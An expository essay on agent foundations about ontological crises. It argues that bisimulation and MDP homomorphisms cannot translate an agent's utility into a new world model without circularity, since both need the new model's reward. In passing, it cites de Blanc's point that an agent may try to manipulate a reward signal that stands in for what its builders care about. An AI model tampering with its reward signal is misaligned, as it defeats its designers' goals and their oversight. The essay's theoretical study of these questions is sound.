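# Bisimulation's dependence on reward, and the circularity in using it to translate values between world models

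## What has to be translated when an agent's world model changes?

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, which describes the states the world can be in, how actions change them and what the agent's sensors show in each. It also needs a goal, which decision theorists usually write as a utility function that gives every state a number for how good it is. If the agent later replaces its world model with a better one, the utility function still covers only the old model's states. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are, call this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the world model.

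One approach is to work out which new states correspond to which old ones and copy the numbers across. Computer scientists have two established tools for matching states by how they behave, bisimulation and MDP homomorphism. Both look like good candidates, but whether they can do this depends on what counts as behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards

Both tools belong to the theory of Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning and Markov Decision Processes*, van Otterlo and Wiering define a state as a description of everything that matters about a situation. In chess, this is the full arrangement of the pieces. For each state and action, the MDP specifies the probability of moving to each possible next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

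Take an agent that controls the heater in a room. Its old model has two states, *cold* and *warm*, and two actions, *heat* and *wait*. Heating a cold room makes it warm with probability 0.9 and leaves it cold with probability 0.1. Waiting leaves a cold room cold. A warm room stays warm under *heat*; under *wait* it stays warm with probability 0.6 and turns cold with probability 0.4. These numbers are the model's dynamics, a word that will mean the transition probabilities alone. (Usage varies. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the "dynamics" include the rewards.)

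The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. Let the reward be 1 in *warm* and 0 in *cold*. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of future rewards. In this total, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected total when the agent starts there and follows the best policy. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to heat always, and *warm* has the value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of *cold* satisfies V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V), so V is about 8.9. *Cold* is worth nearly as much as *warm*, even though it has no reward of its own, because it leads to *warm* so quickly.

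*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a world model as a pair of rules, one for which states produce which observations and one for how actions change the state. Removing the observations and adding a reward turns a world model into an MDP.

### Reward and utility

The reward in an MDP can depend on the action and the outcome as well as the state. The textbook chapter gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. With a high battery, the robot expects more reward from searching than from waiting. If it searches with a low battery, the reward depends on whether the battery runs out, in which case it is −3. A utility function on states could not reproduce these rewards, because it would assign one number to *high* and one to *low*, whatever the robot does there.

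We can turn a utility U on states into a reward by setting R(s, a) = U(s) for every action a, so that at each step the agent receives the utility of its current state. Two states then have equal rewards exactly when they have equal utilities. We can convert a reward into a utility directly only if the reward in each state is the same for all actions. Otherwise we have to enlarge the states, for example by including the previous state and action in the description of the current one.

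One could also reward the agent for the state it enters rather than the one it occupies. From a fixed starting state, this never changes which policy is best, since the discounted total differs only by a constant and a positive factor. But the expected reward of a state would then depend on its transition probabilities, and the arguments about bisimulation rely on keeping the two separate. The type of reward can affect results as well as notation. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) examines when two sets of transition probabilities make the same actions optimal for every reward, and defines a separate equivalence for rewards on states, on state-action pairs, and on whole transitions.

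In reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward as a signal from its environment, whereas it works out a utility on states from its own model. Levine warns that an agent trained on a reward signal does not necessarily adopt that reward as its effective utility once in use. Utility is what matters for translation between models, because it is defined on the old model's states and those are gone once the model changes, while a reward signal can keep arriving.

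Levine lets utility depend on trajectories, which are complete histories of states, observations and actions. This is more general than assigning a number to each state, but the utility function still has to be translated when the world model changes, because trajectories include the model's hidden states. His formal treatment keeps the world model fixed and changes only the beliefs within it, which he calls somewhat unrealistic because real agents revise their models too.

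### The ontological crisis

The usual form of the problem comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his account, a programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to assign numbers to the model's states, and so must understand the model. An agent permanently tied to such a model would not be very powerful. It should be able to start with that model and then move to a better one, perhaps one that it learned from experience and that no programmer has ever inspected.

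In de Blanc's notation, the old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. The utility function U maps the states of O₀ to real numbers. The agent now believes that O₁ models its environment more accurately, but U is not defined on the states of O₁. Until the agent has a utility function for those states, it cannot plan towards its goal, however good its new predictions are.

His example is an agent taught classical physics that aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so under the old model the agent can calculate the temperature from those movements and compare it with the target. Then the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can no longer use its old method to get from a state to a temperature, and from there to a utility. The agent may predict what happens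 in the region better than before but still have no way to rank possible futures.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, has a companion case about an agent built to make diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei. The common-sense response would be to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons and carry on. In another Arbital scenario, the designers allow only classical atomic models, and the simplest one that fits the evidence is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation. Refusing the new model therefore does not preserve the goal in any useful sense.

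People can also have to rebuild their preferences when their view of the world changes. The wiki at LessWrong, a forum where much of this literature appeared, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that rested on it. But most people kept their ordinary concerns when physicists replaced classical atoms with quantum fields. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so even a radical change to the low-level model leaves those values intact.

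Defining the temperature goal on rooms rather than atoms may well help, but it does not remove the problem. The agent still has to know which states of its quantum model are states of a warm room, and Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels do not match perfectly and need translating into one another. They also leave open what happens to values if the high-level model is the one that changes.

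### Carrying the utility across

De Blanc's basic move is to look for a map φ (the Greek letter phi) that sends each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state n in two steps: find the old state φ(n), then look up its utility. Mathematicians write the combined function as U∘φ, so that

(U∘φ)(n) = U(φ(n)).

This is the translated utility. It assigns a value to every new state, and together with the new model's dynamics it gives the agent a complete planning problem.

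Suppose the agent in the heated room adopts a new model with four states, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, none of which is named *cold* or *warm*.

| New state | Next state after *heat* | Next state after *wait* | Chance of *y* or *z* after *heat* | Chance of *y* or *z* after *wait* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | *w* 0.1, *y* 0.9 | *w* 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *x* | *x* 0.1, *y* 0.3, *z* 0.6 | *x* 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *y* | *y* 1 | *y* 0.6, *w* 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
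| *z* | *z* 1 | *z* 0.6, *w* 0.1, *x* 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |

One possible φ maps *w* and *x* to *cold* and *y* and *z* to *warm*. The translated utility is then 0 for *w* and *x* and 1 for *y* and *z*.

Although utility is transferred from the old model to the new one, the map runs from new to old because this gives each new state exactly one number. A map from old to new could leave some new states without a utility. If it sent *cold* to *w* and *warm* to *y*, for example, *x* and *z* would get none. And if the new model were coarser than the old one, such a map might send both *cold* and *warm* to the same new state, which would then get both 0 and 1.

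De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that a new state may correspond to a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility of a new state n is then the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities, Σₛ φ(s | n) × U(s). A new state that φ maps to *cold* and *warm* with equal probability gets 0.5. He imagines that in practice, before anyone switches the agent on, a programmer would write the utility for one comprehensible model and a procedure would translate it to every other model the agent might come to believe.

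The difficulty is all in choosing φ, since composing U with it is trivial. Even if φ is deterministic, there are 2⁴ = 16 maps from the four new states to the two old ones, and each gives a well-defined utility. One sends every state to *warm*, which leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Another swaps the two groups, so that *w* and *x* count as *warm*, and an agent using it would let the room go cold even though it planned perfectly. The formula U∘φ can't rule out these maps, so a translation needs a separate standard for choosing φ.

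### Why behaviour looks like the right guide

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should be close to such a matching. His reason is that both models should resemble the same reality, and so should resemble each other. This is an expectation about good models rather than a theorem, and Levine still considers it an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another.

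The idea works well in the heated room. The first map matches the old model's behaviour exactly. As the last two columns of the table show, *w* and *x* have the old model's probabilities for *cold*, and *y* and *z* have those for *warm*. The map that exchanges the groups does not match, because it labels *w* as *warm*, but heating in *w* leads to a state that it labels *cold* with probability 0.9. In the old model, a warm room stays warm under *heat*.

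The first map also sorts the new states into two groups, {*w*, *x*} and {*y*, *z*}. This is a partition, meaning that every state belongs to exactly one group, and the groups are called blocks. Splitting blocks gives a refinement of the partition, and the original partition is coarser than the refinement. Planning researchers were using partitions long before anyone applied them to ontological crises, because realistic MDPs often have too many states to solve directly. They hope to treat each block as a single state, solve the smaller problem and carry the solution back to the original MDP (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*).

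For this to be safe, all states in a block must have the same probability of moving into each block under each action. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that if the states in each block also have equal rewards, an exact solution of the small model gives an exact solution of the large one. In the example, the value 8.9 carries over unchanged to *w* and *x*, and the value 10 to *y* and *z*.

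There is a graded version for states that behave almost alike. Ferns and her co-authors defined a distance between states which is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, that is, equivalent under the standard definition of behaving alike. In the form that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives to their result, the optimal values V\* of two states s and s′ satisfy

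|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

where d is the distance. States that behave alike are worth alike, and states that behave nearly alike are worth nearly alike. For someone who has to assign worth to unfamiliar states, it is hard to imagine a more inviting theorem.

Under the standard definitions of bisimulation and MDP homomorphism, states behave alike only if both their rewards and their transitions match. Using these definitions to translate an agent's values into a new world model is circular because it requires the reward on the new model, which is what the agent is trying to find.

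## Where does the reward enter the definitions of bisimulation and homomorphism?

Dean and Givan handle transitions and rewards separately in their minimisation algorithm, which makes it the easiest place to see what each contributes. They call a partition homogeneous if, for any blocks B and C, any states p and q in C and any action a, the probability of moving into B is the same from p as from q:

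Σ_{r∈B} P(r | p, a) = Σ_{r∈B} P(r | q, a).

This is the transition condition. It compares only probabilities, so a partition can be homogeneous whatever the rewards are. Many partitions may qualify, and the partition that gives every state its own block always does.

The algorithm therefore needs a starting point. Dean and Givan introduce an initial partition to encode "certain basic distinctions among states". In a classical planning problem, it would have one block for the states that satisfy the goal and another for the rest. In an MDP, they group the states by reward, so that two states share a block exactly when they have equal rewards under every action. The algorithm then runs as follows:

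1. Look for an unstable block, meaning a block C whose states differ in their probability of moving into some block B under some action.
2. Split C into smaller blocks, each containing the states that have the same probability of moving into B.
3. Repeat until every block is stable.

A split only separates states that have to be separated. Suppose that p and q shared a block in some homogeneous refinement of the current partition. B would be a union of that refinement's blocks, and p and q would have the same probability of moving into each of them, so their total probabilities of moving into B would be equal. If those totals differ, p and q must be separated. The order of the splits therefore doesn't matter, and each initial partition has exactly one coarsest homogeneous refinement. Splitting more than necessary makes the reduced model larger, but it still gives optimal solutions.

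The reward affects the resulting partition only through the initial partition. After that, the algorithm looks only at the dynamics.

### One model, two initial partitions

In the four-state model of the heated room, the room is cold in *w* and *x* and warm in *y* and *z*. Suppose the room also contains a vase, which is cracked in *w* and *y* and whole in *x* and *z*. On this reading of the transition table, the vase can crack only when the temperature changes. Heating in *x* cracks it with probability 0.3, and waiting in *z* cracks it with probability 0.1. Once cracked, it stays cracked.

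First let the reward be 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. The initial partition is {*w*, *x*}, {*y*, *z*}. As the transition table showed, *w* and *x* have the same probability of moving into the warm block under each action, and so do *y* and *z*. Both blocks are stable, so the algorithm stops at once.

Now let the reward be 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a cracked one, with the same dynamics. The initial partition is {*w*, *y*}, {*x*, *z*}, and these are the probabilities of moving into the first block:

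| State | Into {*w*, *y*} after *heat* | Into {*w*, *y*} after *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1 | 1 |
| *y* | 1 | 1 |
| *x* | 0.3 | 0 |
| *z* | 0 | 0.1 |

The block {*w*, *y*} is stable, but *x* and *z* differ, so the algorithm splits them. Neither *w* nor *y* can lead to *x* or *z*, so {*w*, *y*} remains stable and the algorithm stops with {*w*, *y*}, {*x*} and {*z*}.

The first partition groups *w* with *x* but not *y*, and the second groups *w* with *y* but not *x*, so neither is a refinement of the other. If the agent cares only about the vase, it has to keep track of the temperature until the vase cracks, because the temperature determines which action is dangerous. After that, it can ignore the temperature.

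In Dean and Givan's example, three yes-or-no variables A, B and C describe each state, and the reward depends only on A. The chance that A holds at the next step depends on the current A and B, so the algorithm groups the states into three blocks, one where A holds, one where B holds but A doesn't, and one where neither holds. C doesn't appear in the reduced model. But C's next value depends on the current B and C, so if the reward depended on C instead of A, the algorithm would keep B and C and drop A.

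### The definition of bisimulation

Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) put the two conditions into a single definition, which Ferns and colleagues restate. An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if any two related states s and s′ satisfy, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every class C of the relation,

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving into C. The first line is the reward condition and the second is the transition condition. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. The largest bisimulation relates all such pairs, and its classes are the blocks that the algorithm produces when the initial partition groups states by reward.

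Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, start the algorithm from the reward partition, whereas Ferns and his co-authors start it from a single block and split on both rewards and transitions. Both versions give the same result. When all the states are in one block, each of them stays in that block with probability 1, so only a difference in rewards can cause the first split.

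Ferns and his co-authors give an example in which a single reward has this effect. It has one action and four states, *s*, *t*, *u* and *v*, of which only *v* may have a nonzero reward. Both *s* and *t* can lead to *v*, but *u* can't. If the reward in *v* is 0, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, *v* is bisimilar only to itself, *s* and *t* are bisimilar only if they lead to *v* with the same probability, and each of them is bisimilar to *u* only if its own probability of leading to *v* is 0. So when the probabilities for *s* and *t* are positive and unequal, any positive reward in *v*, however small, splits the single class into four.

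### MDP homomorphism

Bisimulation compares the effects of the same action in two states. In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) also wanted to match states that behave alike under different actions. They consider a grid symmetric about the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Moving east from a cell on one side of the diagonal brings the agent one step closer to the goal, and so does moving north from the mirror-image cell. Dean and Givan's algorithm can't merge the two cells, because it would have to match *east* with *north*.

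A homomorphism from an MDP M to an MDP M′ has two parts. The map f sends the states of M onto the states of M′. For each state s there is also a map g_s, which sends the actions available in s onto those available in f(s). For all states s and s′ and every action a available in s, the maps must satisfy

(1) P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = the probability of moving from s into the block of s′ under a, and

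(2) R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

The block of s′ is the set of states with the same image under f as s′. Equation (1) is the transition condition and equation (2) is the reward condition. Ravindran and Barto say that the resulting partition has the "stochastic substitution property" if it meets the transition condition, and that it is "reward respecting" if it meets the reward condition. They prove that the partition from a homomorphism always has both properties.

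In the vase example, *x* and *z* can't merge even if the actions are renamed, because the vase cracks with probability 0.3 in one case and 0.1 in the other. Suppose instead that waiting in *z* leads to *w* with probability 0.3 and to *x* with probability 0.1. A homomorphism could then map *x* and *z* to one state, *whole*, and *w* and *y* to another, *cracked*. The reduced model would have the actions *change* and *keep*, where *change* stands for heating in *x* and for waiting in *z*. Renaming actions can make a reduced model smaller, but it can also allow more than one homomorphism between the same two models.

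The reward condition also applies when we compare two separate MDPs. Even-Dar and Mansour call two MDPs equivalent if both map onto a third MDP in a way that preserves transitions and rewards. In their approximate version, each reward in either MDP must lie within a tolerance ε of the corresponding reward in the third.

### The proof that optimal values carry over

Ravindran and Barto prove that a homomorphism preserves optimal values by induction on the number of steps left. Let Q_m(s, a) be the highest expected discounted total that the agent can get by taking action a in state s and then acting for m more steps. Let V_m(s) be the largest of these numbers over all the actions available in s. A prime marks the same quantities in M′. With no further steps, the total is just the immediate reward, so

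Q₀(s, a) = R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = Q′₀(f(s), g_s(a)).

The middle equality is the reward condition. Now suppose that the result holds for m − 1 steps. Since g_s covers every action available in f(s), it follows that V_{m−1}(s) = V′_{m−1}(f(s)) for every state s. The result for m steps then takes four lines, in which t runs over the states of M′:

| Q_m(s, a) equals | Reason |
|---|---|
| R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) V_{m−1}(s′) | Definition of Q_m |
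| R(s, a) + γ Σ_t P′(f(s), g_s(a), t) V′_{m−1}(t) | Result for m − 1, and the transition condition |
| R′(f(s), g_s(a)) + γ Σ_t P′(f(s), g_s(a), t) V′_{m−1}(t) | **Reward condition** |
| Q′_m(f(s), g_s(a)) | Definition of Q′_m |

As m grows, Q_m approaches the optimal value, so the equality also holds for optimal values. The transition condition can only extend an equality of values by one step. The proof needs the reward condition to establish the first equality and again at every later step.

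Ravindran and Barto go on to define two states as equivalent if their actions can be paired so that the probabilities of moving into each block agree. This definition leaves out the condition on immediate reward, so their corollary that equivalent states have equal optimal values is false as written. For example, two states that both lead with certainty to the same third state are equivalent under the definition, but if one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, their values differ by 1. The omission does not affect the theorem itself.

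The old two-state model of the heated room shows what goes wrong without equation (2). If we send both *cold* and *warm* to a single state m and leave the actions as they are, equation (1) holds, because both actions take m to m with probability 1. But if m has reward r, its value is 10r, which can't equal both 8.9 and 10. The merged model also can't help us choose actions, because every policy is optimal in it, even always waiting. In the real room, always waiting gives *cold* a value of 0 and *warm* a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 2.2.

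When both conditions hold, an optimal policy for M′ also yields an optimal policy for M. Ravindran and Barto point out that equal values alone would not guarantee this. When the reward is for a whole vase, *x* and *z* both have an optimal value of 10, since the agent can keep the vase safe forever from either state. But it has to wait in *x* and heat in *z*, so if a reduced model merged the two states without renaming the actions, no action would be safe in both.

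### The reward gap in the bisimulation metric

A tiny change in a reward or a probability can make bisimilar states cease to be bisimilar. The distance that Ferns and his co-authors defined to avoid this, the bisimulation metric, is the smallest function d that satisfies

d(s, s′) = max_a [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T K_d(P_{s,a}, P_{s′,a}) ].

The first term is the reward gap. In the second, P_{s,a} is the distribution over next states after action a in s. K_d is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total needed to rearrange one distribution into the other when moving probability p from state u to state v adds p · d(u, v) to the total. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1, and a natural choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. Two optimal values then differ by at most d/c_R, which is the earlier bound on a different scale.

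Applying the formula repeatedly, starting with every distance at 0, gives d. In the first round, moving probability between states adds nothing, so each distance is the weighted reward gap. For *cold* and *warm* in the old model, with γ = 0.9, this is 0.1. In the second round, the transitions also contribute. The largest difference is under *wait*, where 0.6 of the probability has to move, so the distance becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.154. It then rises to 0.183 and converges to about 0.217. If the reward gap were 0 for every pair of states, every distance would stay at 0.

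In the four-state model, the distances depend on which reward the agent has:

| Pair | Distance with a reward for warmth | Distance with a reward for a whole vase |
|---|---|---|
| *w* and *x* | 0 | 1 |
| *w* and *y* | 0.22 | 0 |
| *x* and *z* | 0.22 | 0.30 |

A change of reward takes *w* and *x* from exact equivalence to a distance of 1, the largest possible, although every transition probability stays the same.

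Researchers have since revised the metric, but reward remains part of it. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the usual reward gap as imprecise and the weights as too rigid, and proposes a new definition of the gap and adaptive weights. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* introduces a metric that accounts for the similarity of actions. Two states have distance 0 under this metric exactly when an MDP homomorphism can merge them, so the metric keeps the reward condition in the definition of a homomorphism. Ferns and Precup, in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, prove that a bisimulation metric is the optimal value function of an MDP they construct by coupling the original MDP with itself.

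### Labels and refused actions

Bisimulation originated in process theory, the study of how computing processes behave and interact. Models in that field often have no rewards, so something else has to provide the first distinctions between states.

One possibility is to label each state with the facts that hold in it. Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* requires bisimilar states to have equal labels, and then compares their transitions. Lecture slides from Radboud University describe the corresponding algorithm for Markov chains, which are like MDPs without actions or rewards. The algorithm starts by grouping states with the same label into a block. In the four-state model, labelling *y* and *z* as *warm* would give the same initial partition as rewarding the agent for warmth.

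Another possibility is that a state can refuse an action. Ferns (2003), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, describes labelled Markov processes as roughly MDPs without rewards. In these processes, the next-state probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that no transition takes place. RWTH Aachen's *Probabilistic bisimulation* treats this remainder as the probability of a deadlock, and its definition of bisimulation contains only the transition condition. This condition can still distinguish a state that always accepts an action from one that always refuses it, because their total probabilities of moving anywhere are 1 and 0. The algorithm can therefore split them even if it starts with a single block. Ferns's metric for these processes has no reward term either.

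For MDPs, Ferns assumes that every action is available in every state and always leads to some next state. These assumptions are common and convenient, and the heated room meets both. Under them, states cannot differ in which actions they refuse, so without labels only the reward can separate the first two states.

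## What happens when the new model's reward is the unknown?

An agent in an ontological crisis knows the dynamics of both models but has a reward only on the old one, R_old(s, a) = U(s). Suppose it looks for a homomorphism from the new model onto the old anyway, to find out which new states stand for which old ones. The homomorphism's state map f would run in the same direction as de Blanc's φ, so f could serve as φ, and the translated utility would be U∘f.

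To keep the notation short, let both models have the same actions and let f leave the actions as they are. For every new state n, old state s and action a, f must satisfy

(1) P_old(s | f(n), a) = the total probability of moving from n, under a, into the new states that f sends to s, and

(2) R_new(n, a) = R_old(f(n), a).

Given a proposed map, the agent can check equation (1) by adding up probabilities, but it can't check equation (2) because the left-hand side is what it is trying to find.

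### The reward condition becomes a definition

Take any map f from the new states onto the old ones that meets the transition condition, and define R_new(n, a) as R_old(f(n), a). Equation (1) holds by assumption and equation (2) by definition, so f is an MDP homomorphism. No other reward would make f a homomorphism, since equation (2) fixes R_new for every state and action. It follows that

*f is a homomorphism for some reward on the new model if and only if f meets the transition condition.*

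So the reward condition rules out no maps. To test f against equation (2), the agent needs R_new, which it can get only by choosing f first. This circularity leaves the agent with too many solutions, because every map that satisfies equation (1) also satisfies equation (2) when R_new is defined using that map. Allowing actions to be renamed doesn't help, because the definition becomes R_new(n, a) = R_old(f(n), g_n(a)), and the extra freedom can only add more solutions.

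This problem did not appear in the heated room example because the transition condition alone determined the map, leaving the reward condition nothing to exclude. Only one of the sixteen maps from *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* to *cold* and *warm* meets the transition condition. Waiting in *w* or *x* changes nothing, whereas waiting in a warm room cools it with probability 0.4, so neither state can map to *warm*. Heating in *y* or *z* changes nothing, whereas heating a cold room usually warms it, so neither can map to *cold*.

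Ravindran and Barto's theorem on optimal values still applies to each of these homomorphisms, so the agent can look up f(n) and follow the old model's best policy. This guarantees that the agent plans correctly for U∘f. The theorem has no bearing on whether U∘f is the right utility.

Equation (2) would be a real test if R_new came from somewhere other than f. De Blanc mentions one such case, an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts, meaning what its sensors deliver. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way. The possible percept sequences stay the same when the model changes, so the new model has a reward before anyone looks for a map. But then the agent can plan in the new model directly, and a homomorphism would only reduce the computation needed. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the environment, and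 a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

### A lamp and its indicator

A smaller example than the heated room shows how the maps can disagree. The old model has one bit, *lit*, and two actions. *Flip* changes the bit and *stay* leaves it alone. Utility is 1 when the bit is on and 0 when it is off.

The new model has two bits, one for a lamp and one for an indicator light on the switch. *Flip* changes both, and *stay* changes neither. In the state (on, off), the lamp is on and the indicator is off. *Flip* exchanges (on, on) with (off, off), and (on, off) with (off, on).

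Since nothing here is random, the transition condition says that f must send the two states in each exchanged pair to different old states. The agent is free to choose which state of each pair counts as lit. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 maps out of the sixteen, and each of them reads off one bit or its negation:

| What counts as "lit" | (on, on) | (off, off) | (on, off) | (off, on) | Best action in (on, off) |
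|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | *stay* |
| Indicator on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | *flip* |
| Lamp off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *flip* |
| Indicator off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *stay* |

The transition condition does exclude some maps. For example, "lit" can't mean that the two bits differ, because *flip* never changes whether they differ. Renaming actions adds no maps, since *stay* in the new model never changes the state and can match only *stay* in the old one.

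With γ = 0.9, a lit state is worth 10 and an unlit state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent in (on, off) that uses the indicator map takes the state to be unlit, so it flips the switch and stays in (off, on) forever, which is optimal under that map. If the lamp was what mattered, the agent gets a total of 1 instead of 10. An agent that starts in the same state and uses the lamp map when the indicator mattered does just as badly, getting 0 instead of 9.

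An agent that starts with both bits equal will never reach a state where they differ, because *flip* and *stay* keep equal bits equal. The lamp map and the indicator map assign the same utility to every state such an agent can reach, which may be why the old model could manage with one bit. But the new model also contains (on, off) and (off, on), and the agent needs a utility for them if it might already be in one of them. Watching what happens there wouldn't help it choose a map either, because all four maps correctly predict that *flip* changes "lit" and *stay* doesn't. A third action that changed only one of the bits could rule out some of the maps.

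To break the tie, the agent would need to know part of R_new. If it knew that (on, on) is worth 1, it could discard the two negated maps. But to choose between the lamp and the indicator, it would also have to know what (on, off) is worth, which is the number it wanted the map to provide.

De Blanc also allows stochastic maps, which widen the choice further. A mixture of the lamp map with weight p and the indicator map with weight 1 − p satisfies the stochastic version of the transition condition, because that condition is linear in the map. The utility of (on, off) is then p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The theorem on optimal values does not hold for such mixtures. With p = ½, both (on, off) and (off, on) have utility 0.5, so the true optimal value is 5, while averaging the old values 10 and 9 gives 9.5.

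### How transfer methods get the missing reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning often match the states of two MDPs, usually to reuse a policy from a source task in a target task. This avoids the circularity because the target task has its own reward. For example, *flip* and *stay* could belong to a target task in which the designer rewards the agent for a lit lamp, and then no values would need to be translated.

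In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, the distance between a source state s and a target state n is the solution of

d(s, n) = max_a [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(n, a)| + γ W(s, n, a) ],

where W(s, n, a) is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. The best map sends each target state to the nearest source state. An agent that follows an optimal source policy through this map then loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest remaining distance. Both the map and the bound depend on R₂, the target's reward.

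In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) extend the distance to models with different actions. They compare each action in one state with its closest counterpart in the other. This comparison includes the reward gap, so matching the actions also requires R₂. Their earlier work also covers the case where the agent must estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples, but the estimated model keeps the original reward function.

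*ExTra* (Santara, Madan and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar distance to guide exploration. While the agent learns the target task by trial and error, it prefers actions close to those an optimal policy would take in a related source task. On grid worlds, it learned faster than agents using standard exploration methods. But the algorithm takes the distances as an input, and they depend on the target's rewards, so the agent relies on information about those rewards before it takes its first step.

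If we define the missing reward as R₂ = U∘f, the distance from n to f(n) is 0 for every transition-respecting f. The calculation starts with all distances at 0. The reward difference between n and f(n) is 0 by definition, and moving the probability of each next state to its image adds no distance, so the distance stays at 0 in every round. The bound on the loss is then also 0. In the lamp example, the distance between *lit* and (on, off) is 0, the minimum, if we define the reward with the lamp map, and 10, the maximum, if we define it with the indicator map.

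Santara and colleagues also describe a matching rule from earlier work on policy transfer. It picks the source state with the largest value minus distance, because this difference is a lower bound on what the transferred action will earn. This caution is sensible when the target reward is known. If the agent applied the rule to the four lamp maps, each with its own reward, every distance would be 0, so the agent would choose by value alone. In each state, it would pick a map that labels the state as lit and conclude that it should stay where it is.

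### When the new model is coarser

If the new model instead has fewer distinctions than the old one, a homomorphism h can map the old states onto the new ones, and equation (2) becomes R_new(h(s), a) = R_old(s, a). If h merges two old states with different rewards for the same action, no R_new can equal both. So we can test h by checking that, for each action, the old reward is constant on every set of states that h merges.

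Work on minimisation goes in this direction. Dean and Givan give each block of the reduced model the reward that all its states share, and Ravindran and Barto do the same.

Reversing the lamp example shows what the test achieves. The old model now has the lamp and the indicator, with utility 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The new model has two states, *up* and *down*, and *flip* switches between them. As before, four maps meet the transition condition. The map that sends indicator-on states to *up* merges (on, on) with (off, on), which have utilities 1 and 0, so the test excludes this map and its negation. The map that sends lamp-on states to *up* passes.

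The map that sends lamp-on states to *down* also passes the test, because it merges the same pairs of states and only swaps the names of the new ones. The map that sends lamp-on states to *up* gives *up* a utility of 1 and *down* a utility of 0, and the other map gives the reverse. An agent with the wrong map would work to keep the lamp off. More generally, the test depends only on which old states a map merges. If two maps merge the same states and both meet the transition condition, they differ by a rearrangement of the new states that leaves the dynamics unchanged, so both pass or both fail.

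The test can also exclude every map. Suppose the old model is the four-state room with the vase, and the new model contains only *cold* and *warm*. Only one map meets the transition condition, and it merges *w*, where the vase is cracked, with *x*, where it is whole. This map passes the test if the agent's utility depends only on warmth, but fails if it depends on the vase. If it fails, the agent usefully learns that its new model can't represent what it cared about, but still has no translation.

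Unfortunately, in the usual examples of ontological crises, the new model makes more distinctions than the old one. When the diamond-making agent learns that atoms have nuclei, for instance, the old utility can't be used to check how the agent assigns reward across the new distinctions.

### The two models side by side

A correspondence between the two models' states can be a relation rather than a map. One could find it by putting both models into a single large MDP, with no transitions between the two parts, and computing which old states are bisimilar to which new ones. Tao and colleagues report that Phillips used this construction for policy transfer. They object to the amount of computation it takes, since it compares all pairs of states in the combined model, while a direct comparison needs only pairs with one state from each model. Both methods require the rewards of both models.

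Partition refinement can't start when it is used for translation, because it has to begin by grouping states with equal rewards, and the new states have no rewards yet. In the lamp example, the old states *lit* and *unlit* go into separate blocks, but the algorithm has no basis for placing the four new states.

Giving the new states a block of their own decides the answer in advance. Refinement only splits blocks, so no new state could end up in a block with an old one. Putting all four new states in *lit*'s block also fails. *Flip* takes *lit* to the other block but takes each new state to another new state, so the algorithm immediately separates *lit* from the new states.

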